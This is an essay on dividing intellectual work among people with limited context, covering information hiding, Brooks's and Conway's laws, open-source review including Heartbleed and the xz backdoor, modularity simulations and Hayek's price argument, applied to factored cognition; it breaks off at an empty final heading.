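In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) observed that advocates of modules usually gave no advice on how to choose them. His example is a program that makes an index of lines, such as book titles. It moves the first word of each line to the end, repeats this for every word, and prints all the results in alphabetical order. "Brave New World" also appears as "New World Brave" and "World Brave New", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

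Most programmers would start with a flowchart and make each step a module. Input reads the lines and packs the characters into memory. Circular Shift makes a table showing where each shifted line begins, Alphabetizing sorts the table, and Output prints the index. A fifth module, Master Control, runs the other four in order. Several modules read the same tables, so the programmers must agree on every detail of the format before they can work separately.

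Parnas instead proposed listing the design decisions most likely to change and giving each one a module that hides it from the rest, which he called information hiding. This version has six modules, including a new one, Line Storage, that contains everything about how characters are stored in memory. A programmer who needs the third character of the second word in line 5 calls CHAR(5, 2, 3) and does not have to know where it is stored.

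He then went through five decisions that might well change:

| Decision that might change | Modules affected when divided by steps | Modules affected when divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | 5 | 1 |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | 5 | 1 |
| Making an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | 3 | 1 |
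| Alphabetizing the whole list at once | at least 2 | 1 |

The five changes require at least 16 module revisions under the first division and five under the second. (Parnas said that two of the changes would affect "every module". If Master Control needed no revision for either, the total would be 14.) Yet the two versions could run as the same program, with identical data and algorithms. They differ in who writes what and in how much each person has to know. A worker in a decomposition tree who splits a question into a first, second and third step is also dividing the work as a flowchart does, and may have to rewrite the later questions if the first answer comes back in an unexpected form.

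The example is small enough that a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two. Parnas said the second version was easier to understand one module at a time, but called this a subjective judgment. He also chose the changes used to compare the two versions. If readers wanted a page number beside each entry, a change nobody had foreseen, the second version would need revisions to at least three modules: Input to read the numbers, Line Storage to keep them, and Output to print them. Parnas also found an oversight in his own interface, which fixed the order of the shifted lines and so ruled out a version that produced them already in alphabetical order.

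Parnas had better evidence from a class project. According to his slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*, he divided a program into five modules and the class into five groups of four. Each student wrote one module from a shared specification, which gave four versions of every module and 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The class tested 25 of these and made them work, though the phrase "made to work" leaves open how much repair they required. That is a small fraction of the possible programs, but 16 well-chosen combinations would be enough to try every version of each module with every version of each other module. The students needed very little context, but Parnas needed much more to write the specification.

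Parnas got the idea from an industrial project. Johan, a developer on a database system, had sketched the format of a control block (a small shared table) on a napkin for Jan, who was working on a compiler. The format later changed, but Jan's team kept using the old one. The two products failed when the company put them together, and it took some time to find out why. Parnas could see that sharing the format was a mistake, but Jan needed something from Johan to do his job. Parnas eventually concluded that the two should have shared a module that hid the format, and exchanged only a specification of its interface.

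Hiding details creates another problem in large systems, because a newcomer may not know which module to open. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss therefore added a "module guide", a hierarchical document that leads designers and maintainers to the parts they need. Whoever writes the guide needs an overview of the system.

### Brooks on communication and conceptual integrity

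Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 during its design phase in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that managers can exchange people for months only when the workers do not have to communicate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. New staff also take up the time of the colleagues who train them. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law, though he admitted it was an outrageous simplification.

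The formula gives the maximum number of channels, and modules reduce the number needed. If fifty people work in five groups of ten, and each pair of groups needs only one channel between them, there are 5 × 45 + 10 = 235 channels. A decomposition tree with fifty workers has just 49, because everyone below the top deals with one person above. That is enough only if workers on different branches, as Jan and Johan would have been, have nothing to tell each other.

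Brooks thought that the most important quality of a system was conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole follows one set of design ideas. He thought this required the design to come from one mind, or from a very few minds in agreement. He had learned this from a mistake he made on Operating System/360. Ten architects offered to write its specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers promised that his team would finish on time, and said they would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave them the work. They also took ten months, their specifications were worse, and he estimated that the resulting lack of unity added a year to debugging. Nobody can check that estimate, since the architects never wrote their version. But the case bears directly on factored cognition, because the design work did not divide well among the many people available.

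Brooks changed his mind about how much programmers should see of each other's work. In 1975 he called Parnas's approach a "recipe for disaster", but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. Everyone on Operating System/360 had a copy of the project workbook, which grew to over 10,000 pages. At two minutes a page, it would have taken more than eight working weeks to read, and it kept changing, so having a copy did not give every programmer an overview.

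His one reservation was that programmers who can't look behind an interface to find out exactly what it means will sometimes misunderstand it and cause bugs. He wrote that either hiding or exposing the inside of modules could end in disaster, but that hiding holds up better when the program has to change. He did not withdraw his argument about conceptual integrity, which is compatible with information hiding. Hiding reduces what the author of a module has to know, but the people who decide what to hide still need to understand how the modules will work together. Peter Naur later argued that documents can't fully convey such understanding.

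### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

The division of work often follows the boundaries between teams, whether or not these suit the problem. Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. In one of his examples, a research contractor assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. He thought this happens because two parts can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, which requires them to communicate.

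Conway later recalled that the Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Researchers have since tested a broader form of it, called the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that people whose parts of a system depend on each other will have ties, such as regular communication or a shared employer, and that there will be few ties between people whose parts do not. The organization may shape the product, as Conway thought, or the product may shape the organization, as when people start talking because their parts interact.

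Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of it. Among the 50 that looked for the pattern in firms and industries, 70 percent found it, 22 percent found it partially and 8 percent did not. A separate group of 64 studies asked how well firms performed with and without mirroring. Some reported more than one result:

| Organization compared with product | Performed well | Performed poorly |
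|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Not mirrored | 13 | 10 |

Firms whose organization mirrored the structure of their products did better on the whole, but more than half of the unmirrored cases also succeeded. In most of these, separate companies collaborated closely on something new that none of them could build alone. The lack of failures among partially mirrored cases is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, management researchers often choose successful firms to study, so firms that tried the same approach and failed may be missing.

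All ten unmirrored failures came from what they call premature modularization. The firms had divided the work as if the parts were independent, and discovered the remaining dependencies too late. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written interface specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started over. The second attempt succeeded, with daily phone calls and frequent meetings. The written specifications were not enough because each side had to learn what the other meant by them.

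In partially mirrored firms, people do separate tasks but know more than those tasks require. This was especially common among systems integrators, the firms responsible for making a whole product work. Their suppliers could design components separately partly because the integrator understood technologies it did not produce. These studies are therefore better evidence that no one has to do everything than that everyone can work with a small piece of context.

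In 2008, Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and Kathleen Carley measured the match between communication and code in more detail. They used a table A of which developer worked on which file, and a table D of which files depend on each other. The product A·D·Aᵀ shows which pairs of developers need to coordinate, and "congruence" is the share of those pairs that actually did. If Ann's file depends on Ben's and Ben's depends on Carl's, two pairs need to coordinate. If only Ann and Ben do, congruence is 50 percent.

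Developers completed changes to the software faster when congruence was higher. The result also depended on how the researchers defined a dependency. Whether files had tended to change together in the past mattered much more than whether they called each other or passed data between them. Files can change together even when the code contains no visible connection between them. This evidence is observational, and developers who coordinate well may be quicker for other reasons. Still, it suggests that people who read only the interfaces will miss some of the colleagues they need to talk to.

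### Open source as the decentralized case

In open-source projects, anyone can read the source code and propose changes. Many contributors are volunteers who choose their own tasks and never meet. If this way of working produces good software without anyone having an overview of the project, it would be strong evidence for factored cognition.

The mirroring hypothesis fits open projects poorly. Of the 18 studies of such projects in Colfer and Baldwin's review, ten found no mirroring, although Colfer and Baldwin considered one of the ten flawed. Developers from different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day, and leading developers worked throughout the code. Colfer and Baldwin explain this partly by the fact that anyone can inspect the current program, change it, run it and undo the change if something breaks. This lets contributors communicate some things through the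 program itself. Workers in Ought's tree have no shared object of this kind to inspect and change.

Open-source code can be easier to divide than commercial code. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) compared the operating system Linux with Mozilla, the web browser that Netscape had developed and then released as open source. Its main measure was propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. Suppose a program has four files, and A depends on B, B on C and C on D. A change to D can affect all four files, a change to C three, a change to B two and a change to A only itself. The propagation cost is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/16, or 62.5 percent. If A, B and C each depended only on D, there would still be three dependencies, but the propagation cost would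 be 7/16, about 44 percent.

Propagation cost is the share of a program's files that a typical change could affect. It was about 5 percent for Linux and about 17 percent for the first open version of Mozilla. Outside developers had found Mozilla's code too complicated to work on, so a team at Netscape redesigned it, and the figure fell to about 3 percent. In a program of 1,700 files, that is a drop from roughly 290 files to 50. Most changes affect far fewer files than they could.

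The redesign shows that an organization can overcome Conway's law if it makes the effort. A close-knit team that could work on the entire browser made that effort, creating separate parts that volunteers with less context could then contribute to.

*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin) later compared pairs of similar products. In every pair, the product from the looser organization was more modular, with differences of up to a factor of eight in how far a change could spread. This study and the review test different things, so their results can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. A loosely organized project may need loosely connected code even if nobody can match particular groups of people to particular modules.

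### Who wrote Apache

*A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) examined the archives of Apache, then the most widely used web server. Fielding had been in Apache's core team from the start. Nearly 400 people had contributed code, but the 15 most active made more than 83 percent of the changes and wrote 88 percent of the added lines. Fixes for reported problems were more widely shared, with the top 15 making about two-thirds of them. About 3,000 people reported problems, and the 15 most active submitted only 5 percent of the reports.

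The work therefore divided best where it required the least knowledge of the program. Someone who reports a crash only has to know what happened on their own machine. Someone who fixes it has to understand the faulty part, and someone who adds a feature has to make it fit the existing program. By Brooks's formula, 15 core developers form 105 pairs, few enough to coordinate through a mailing list.

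Apache's structure was also designed deliberately. The project began in February 1995 as a collection of fixes to an existing server. In July the group replaced the old code with a new architecture designed by one person, Robert Thau, and moved the features to it. The architecture separated the core functions from optional features. Developers then came to "own" the parts they had written. Others respected their opinions about those parts, but ownership gave them no formal rights. All the core developers were responsible for checking a mailing list that showed every change. Even in this decentralized project, a small group knew the program well and kept track of its development.

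James Howison and Kevin Crowston described another way open-source projects avoid coordination. In their 2014 theory, most work proceeds in layers. One programmer, usually working alone, adds something small that is useful at once, and the next programmer builds on the result. When a feature is too big for one person, programmers often postpone it until later additions have made it easier.

This resembles factored cognition in that each contribution is small, but nobody divides a distant goal into subquestions in advance. Each contributor starts from a working program and can see at once whether the new version works. The method also depends on being able to wait. A volunteer project may put off a difficult feature for years, but a worker in a decomposition tree has to answer the question or pass it on.

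### Many eyeballs, Heartbleed and xz

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source, summed up its supposed advantage in finding mistakes as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. If each reader has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a bug, 50 readers will all miss it about 8 percent of the time, but two readers will both miss it about 90 percent of the time. The law therefore depends on how many of the people who are free to read the code actually do.

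Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. One OpenSSL developer had reviewed the code before accepting it. The bug was in released versions from March 2012 until April 2014, when the project fixed it after researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it independently.

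Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time. Apache's users helped by reporting things that had gone wrong, but OpenSSL's users could not do the same for the Heartbleed bug because it caused no visible failure in ordinary use. To find it, somebody had to read the code or test it with false lengths. The library was meant to spare other programmers from studying encryption, so a programmer who used it could follow the interface perfectly and still be exposed.

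An attacker deliberately compromised xz, a set of tools for compressing data. One unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes over a long period, while other accounts, probably false, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor, hidden code that would let the attacker run commands on other people's machines.

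A reviewer reading the public code would not have seen the whole attack, because the main part was disguised as compressed test data and the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged releases, not in the repository where developers review changes. The attack targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH does not itself need xz, but some Linux distributions had modified it to work with another system component, systemd, whose library loaded the one from xz. OpenSSH's developers could have checked every line of their own program without finding the danger, because other people had connected it to xz.

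Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor in March 2024, before most stable Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions. He noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time, and he traced the delay through several layers of software to xz. This partly supports Raymond, since an outsider found the problem and could investigate it because the code was open. But reading only the repository would not have been enough, however many people did it. Freund found the backdoor because it caused a noticeable slowdown and he traced that slowdown beyond the program he was testing.

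### The limits of review

Open source projects can easily add contributors, but adding people who can judge their work is much harder. Mockus and colleagues reported that very few Apache developers monitored the database of problem reports, and that the project relied on one or two volunteers to sort them. Slashdot's *Problems With the Firefox Development Process* (2005) quoted Mike Connor, a core Firefox developer, warning that of the six people who could review changes to the browser, four were absent and one did few reviews.

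AI-written contributions have widened the gap, because a contributor can now produce a plausible change or bug report in minutes. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year were what he called AI slop, and that only about 5 percent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At the low end, that is 20 reports × 3 people × half an hour, or 30 person-hours per real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026 the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

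Bug reports produced with AI can be useful. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a list of possible bugs he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Rogers had chosen the tools and looked through the results before sending them. Better AI systems reduce the number of false reports, but even when a report is correct, someone still has to decide whether the repair suits the rest of the program. AI reviewers can do some of this work too. However, if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them, just as two human computers using the same misprinted table would make the same error.

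Some maintainers have responded by refusing all outside code. In January 2026 the drawing library tldraw began closing pull requests (proposed code changes) from people outside its team. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, still wanted outsiders to report bugs and discuss what the software should do. He argued that once a maintainer can generate code as easily as a stranger can, the code is no longer the valuable part of a contribution.

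## When a division of work stops fitting the problem

A well-chosen set of modules can work for a team for years and then stop fitting the problem, because the best way to combine the parts may change while the parts stay much the same. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied companies in this position and argued that experience with the old product made the change harder to notice.

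### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

Component knowledge is knowledge of each part of a product, such as how to design the motor of an electric fan. Architectural knowledge is knowledge of how the parts fit together, for example that the way to a quieter fan is to work on the motor and the housing together. An innovation can make either kind obsolete, or both, or neither:

| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
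|---|---|---|
| **Ideas behind the parts stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Ideas behind the parts change** | Modular: a digital telephone dial replaces an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

These are differences of degree. A portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the motor now sits in the room instead of behind the ceiling, so its size affects the other parts in new ways.

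Once an industry settles on a standard design, companies stop comparing architectures and work on improving the parts. A fan maker might set up a motor group and a blade group, which meet every week because their parts affect each other. The controller's designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque but not its materials, so they stop reading about materials. When a familiar problem comes up, engineers first try whatever solved it last time. Henderson and Clark call these habits communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies. In this account the organization comes to copy the product, which is the reverse of Conway's law.

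The habits save a lot of time, and people can follow them without remembering the reasons. If the architecture changes, the motor and blade groups will keep meeting every week, perhaps about the wrong things, and no one may be responsible for an interaction that used to be unimportant. A radical innovation at least makes it obvious that the company has to learn something. In the 1970s, body engineers at one car company designed a hood in a new, lighter steel using their normal methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, although no one knew quite why. In tests, the new hood vibrated with the engine.

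### Five generations of aligners

Chip makers use a photolithographic aligner to copy a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The machine holds a patterned mask in position while light shines through it onto a light-sensitive coating. For every aligner development project between 1962 and 1986, Henderson and Clark collected research costs and sales. They also interviewed more than a hundred people and sent them the resulting histories to correct. The core technologies hardly changed in those years, but the way the parts worked together changed four times:

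| Generation | How it works | Largest seller | Share of the previous generation's largest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection | Mirrors project the mask's image | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
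| Second stepper | Larger lens, separate alignment for each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are based on all sales up to 1986, when second-generation steppers were still new. No company led in more than one generation, although nearly every leader had invested heavily in the next one.

Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mask and wafer touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel. A gap-setting mechanism separates them only while the machine lines them up, so it doesn't have to be very accurate. In a proximity aligner, the same mechanism must hold the mask at exactly the right height throughout the exposure, and its accuracy depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine. That year Kasper started selling an aligner that could work in either mode, with a slightly modified version of the old mechanism.

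Customers rarely used the proximity mode. When they complained about its accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. A Kasper team later examined Canon's proximity aligner, judged it by the criteria they used for their own machines, and called it "merely a copy". Canon had redesigned the gap mechanism, but the team did not consider that feature important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

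GCA also called its rival's machine a copy at first. Its engineers were organized by component and could push each component to its limits, but Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the aligner, and few people at GCA were responsible for that interaction.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Many interviewees were recalling events from years before and knew how they had turned out, and Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it had gone through several such upheavals. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management. Canon and Nikon may have benefited from being Japanese. American lithography companies' market share fell from nearly 90 percent to less than 20 percent in about ten years, which Pieczulewski links partly to the rapid growth of Japan's chip market. That would not explain why Perkin-Elmer lost to GCA, since both were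 American.

Another possible explanation is that established companies have less reason to develop products that would replace their own. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested this with data from the same field study. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as economic theory predicts, but when they tried to exploit radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. Weak incentives could explain why a company invested little, but not why its research was less productive. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, all the innovations were incremental in the economic sense, and the "radical" ones were those that required companies to work in a very different way. Kaplan and Henderson (2005) wrote that there was plenty of evidence that large firms struggle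 with such changes, and many conflicting explanations, but no comprehensive theory.

### Two teams that cannot improve alone

A bad division can trap people even if they misread nothing. Suppose that two teams each control one yes/no choice, and that the product's value depends on both:

| | Team B chooses 0 | Team B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A chooses 0** | 2 | 1 |
| **Team A chooses 1** | 1 | 3 |

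If both teams start at 0, either team would reduce the value from 2 to 1 by switching alone, so each is right not to switch. They can reach 3 only by switching together. If the starting choices are random and chance decides which team moves first, they end up stuck at 2 half the time. Both teams already know exactly how well the whole product performs, so better feedback would not help.

Marengo and Dosi studied the general case in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*. A problem consists of N yes/no choices, and a division of labour groups them into blocks. At each step one block tries a new combination of its choices and keeps it if the whole does at least as well as before. A single block containing every choice can always reach the best solution, but they prove that for some problems no finer division is guaranteed to. If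 the second-best solution differs from the best in every choice, anyone who arrives at the second-best can improve only by changing every choice at once, and the two teams are the smallest example of this.

Sometimes moving a boundary is enough. *Problem-Solving Behaviours, Organisational Forms and the Complexity of Tasks* (Dosi, Hobday and Marengo, 2000) gives an example with three choices, in which the best solution is 100 and the second-best is 010. Three separate teams can get stuck at 010, but a team that controls the first two choices can go straight from there to 100, and the third choice can stay separate. It is hard to know where to put the boundary, though. The paper's procedure for finding the smallest safe blocks of choices starts from a ranking of all the solutions, and anyone who has that ranking already knows the best one. Dosi, Hobday and Marengo conclude that finding the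 best division is harder than solving the problem, and infer that firms have to work out their organization while they work on the problem.

Even slight interdependence makes a problem hard to divide safely. In random problems with 12 choices, where each choice depended on only a few others, the smallest safe division usually had a block with all or nearly all of the choices. Much smaller blocks become possible if any of the best few solutions will do, and each choice removed from the largest block halves the expected search time. A block of 12 choices has 4,096 possible settings, while a block of six has 64. In nearly decomposable problems, using smaller blocks to speed up the search reduces the quality of the solution only slightly.

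An early comparison can favor the wrong division of work. Marengo and Dosi compared 12 teams that each controlled one choice with an undivided team, on a problem that could not be safely divided. The 12 teams soon got stuck, though they stayed ahead for the first 180 steps. The undivided team kept improving and found the best solution after more than 3,000 steps.

### Dividing too finely and too coarsely

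Many teams see only how well their own part is doing. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated this with 30 yes/no choices in five groups of six, with strong links within each group and a few weak links between groups. The simulated designers did not know the groups and divided the choices into between one and 30 equal modules. In every period, each module tried changing one of its choices and kept the change if its own performance improved, regardless of the effect on other modules. Performance could range from 0 to 1, with a random starting point scoring about 0.5.

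| Number of modules | Average performance after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663, still rising slowly |
| 5 (the true number) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575, going up and down |

Small mistakes did little harm. Designs with three or six modules did not differ statistically from those with five, but designs with ten or more did significantly worse. The undivided design was slow because it tried only one change per period, but it had reached 0.685 by period 1,000.

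Changes in some of the 30 modules kept undoing improvements in others. Suppose two teams each choose 0 or 1, and team A's part works better when the choices match, while team B's works better when they differ. If both start at 0, B switches to 1, A switches to match, B switches back to 0, and A follows. Each change improves that team's own part, but after four changes both teams are back at 0.

Something similar happened to Intel's Itanium processor, according to a press account that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote. As many as 500 people worked on it, in groups that designed separate modules without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together. When a manager first assembled them in mid-1996, they took up more silicon than Intel could manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module disrupted the timing in others, and a single change could create work for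 several hundred colleagues.

Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who are unsure to use too few modules rather than too many, but whether this is better depends on how firms look for improvements. When the simulated firms only copied whole modules from one another, too many modules did less harm than too few, because a large module brings more unsuitable choices with it. When firms also made their own changes, the average penalty was 0.0059 for each module too few and 0.0075 for each module too many. The two penalties are fairly close, so 30 modules did very poorly partly because a designer can have 25 modules too many but only four too few.

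The advice is also difficult to apply to factored cognition. In the simulation, a team responsible for all 30 choices can see how a change affects every one of them with no extra effort. A worker with bounded context can't do that, and may have to accept a division that is too fine.

### Reorganizing and starting again

One reply is that firms can reorganize, or new firms will replace those that don't. The aligner industry supports this. While the leading firms were losing their positions, the smallest feature that an aligner could print shrank from at least 15 microns to less than half a micron. Chip makers got much better machines even though Kasper failed.

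Replacement worked because each newcomer built a complete machine that customers could compare with the old ones, but building a complete machine is expensive. Intel and Hewlett-Packard committed to a single design for their Itanium project, which had an estimated cost of $5 billion. Selection also can't choose a division that nobody has tried. Marengo and Dosi simulated 100 organizations with random divisions of labour and replaced the worst ten every ten steps, half of them with new organizations that copied the best performers' divisions. Several divisions survived, and the organizations settled on several solutions of similar value instead of all finding the best one.

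Reorganizing depends on someone noticing that the old division no longer fits, and Kasper's engineers didn't notice. One precaution is to divide less to begin with. When Marengo and Dosi kept changing which solutions were good, organizations with larger blocks took over, even when the choices were independent of each other. A team that can change many things at once recovers faster from a bad position.

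Another option is to treat the division as provisional. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography until the mid-1990s, when the Dutch company ASML began to gain on them. In *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, Chuma (2005) argues that ASML made better use of "interim modularity", an incomplete division into modules that still helps specialists communicate while they are developing the machine by trial and error. Chuma and Aoshima, however, deny that a modular product was a major source of ASML's success. Both claims can be right, because a rough division may help during development whether or not the finished machine is very modular.

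### Who could see a bad split in a decomposition tree

A decomposition tree can divide each question afresh instead of keeping the departments from the last one, but it can still get stuck in the same way as the two teams. Suppose that a worker gives the teams' two choices to two assistants, one each, and tells each assistant that the other choice is currently 0. Each correctly answers that their own choice should stay at 0, and combining the answers gives the worker the inferior result. Only the worker can ask about changing both. With two choices there are just four combinations to check, but with 30 there are more than a billion, so the worker needs some idea of which choices need to be considered together.

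That idea will come from previous experience, as it did at Kasper. A language model that has learned to divide one kind of problem may divide a new one the same way because the two problems look similar, and copies of the model are likely to agree with that division.

If two workers' answers depend on each other and neither knows it, the first person who could notice is the lowest one above both of them. In a tree where everyone has 100 assistants, that is the person at the top for about 99 percent of pairs picked at random from the bottom level. A good division would keep most dependencies within one branch, but the ones it overlooks may span branches. The person at the top also sees only what the people in between passed on, and they may have left out the crucial detail because it seemed irrelevant, much as Kasper's team ignored the gap mechanism.

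It would help if workers reported the assumptions behind their answers, and if someone checked the combined result against the original question before accepting it. The work of carrying out a plan can still be divided very finely. In the simulations in *The Uneasy Organizational Matching Between Distribution of Knowledge, Division of Labor* (Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo, 2002), organizations did best when their picture of the problem grouped the choices correctly and this work was divided as finely as possible, as it was in de Prony's workshop.

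A tree has one big advantage over a company because it can drop a bad division without closing a department. Its users could run several trees that begin with different splits and keep the best answer, as chip makers did with aligners. But chip makers could measure the pattern on the wafer, while someone who asks a tree for a long argument or a plan may have no such test and may not be able to tell which answer is best.

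## Dispersed knowledge and the price system

The chip makers who chose Canon's aligners over Kasper's could compare the machines on sale and buy the one that worked better, without having to understand gap mechanisms. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a whole economy depends on such choices. He held that each person making them knows only a small part of what matters, and that prices coordinate the choices. If he was right, people with bounded context solve an enormous problem every day without anyone having an overview of it.

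### Hayek's argument

If one person knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, Hayek wrote, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. Society's actual problem is different because nobody has all those facts. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Much of the knowledge that matters is local. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week.
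2. No central office can collect this knowledge in time. It changes daily, people hold much of it in no organized form, and statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.
3. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions.
4. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, but only how scarce the things they use have become compared with other things.
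5. They can read that from prices.

Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a source of supply disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way the price rises. People who use tin buy less of it or switch to substitutes, the substitutes become scarcer, and the people who use those adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what happened, and they don't need to. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials. He expected tens of thousands of people to move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he did not think their adjustments would be perfect.

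The second premise is weaker now than it was in 1945, at least for anything a scanner can record. A retailer can track the stock of every shop by the minute, but it is harder to collect what a foreman would think of only when a delivery failed.

The first premise limits how far the argument supports factored cognition. Hayek stressed how much people still have to learn on the job after their theoretical training, so his shipper needs a great deal of experience but little outside news. Markets are evidence that people can coordinate through very small messages, but not that they can work with very little knowledge.

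Hayek was taking part in a long dispute over central planning. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that planners could not calculate rationally without markets for machines and raw materials. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could announce prices itself and raise the price of whatever ran short. By 1945, even some supporters of planning accepted that they needed prices. Hayek still objected that economists kept assuming someone already had the facts.

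### A price as a computation

To illustrate Lange's procedure, suppose two units of an organization share a machine that is available for 8 hours a day. The first unit gets a benefit of 10x − x²/2 from x hours, and the second gets 6y − y²/2 from y hours. An extra hour is therefore worth 10 − x to the first and 6 − y to the second, and each value falls as that unit gets more time.

A coordinator who knows neither formula announces a price p per hour. Each unit asks for time until an extra hour is worth no more than p, so the requests are 10 − p and 6 − p. If they add up to more than 8, the coordinator raises the price by a quarter of the excess and asks again:

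| Price | First unit asks for | Second unit asks for | Excess over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3.75 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| approaches 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

At p = 4 the first unit gets 6 hours and the second gets 2. The total benefit is 42 + 10 = 52, compared with 48 for an even split. No other division does better, because an extra hour is then worth exactly 4 to each unit.

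Suppose the second unit finds a new use for the machine and its benefit becomes 10y − y²/2. The price rises to 6 and each unit gets 4 hours. The first unit gives up two hours without learning why, like Hayek's users of tin. It needed only one number about the second unit, the price, much as someone forecasting temperatures in room A of Simon's building needed only the average temperature of room B.

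This works even if nobody pays anything. The units could be two departments of a hospital that care only about its patients and use the price as a figure in a calculation. Even with this shared goal, they would still have to find out which of them has the better use for each hour.

### When one price is not enough

The procedure relies on each extra hour being worth less than the one before. Suppose instead that the benefits are x² and y², perhaps because one long run of the machine is worth much more than several short ones. After paying, the first unit gains x² − px = x(x − p), which is largest at x = 8 if p is below 8 and at x = 0 if p is above 8. The same is true for the second unit, so both ask for the whole day at any price below 8 and for nothing at any price above it.

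At a price of exactly p = 8, each unit is indifferent between using the machine all day and not using it at all, so the price does not determine which unit should get it. Giving either unit the whole day produces a benefit of 64, twice that of an even split, but someone has to choose the unit and tell them both.

One extra message fixes that case, but in others no price per hour works. Suppose the first unit's benefit from x hours is x² and the second's from y hours is 20y − 2y². The best division is again 6 hours and 2, with a total benefit of 68, but at any price per hour the first unit still wants either all the hours or none. The coordinator would have to offer it a package, such as 6 hours for 30 or no time at all, and would have to know that 6 was the right size. It may be simpler for each unit to report its benefit for every whole number of hours. Each report needs only eight numbers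 because the hours are interchangeable.

### How much people have to tell each other

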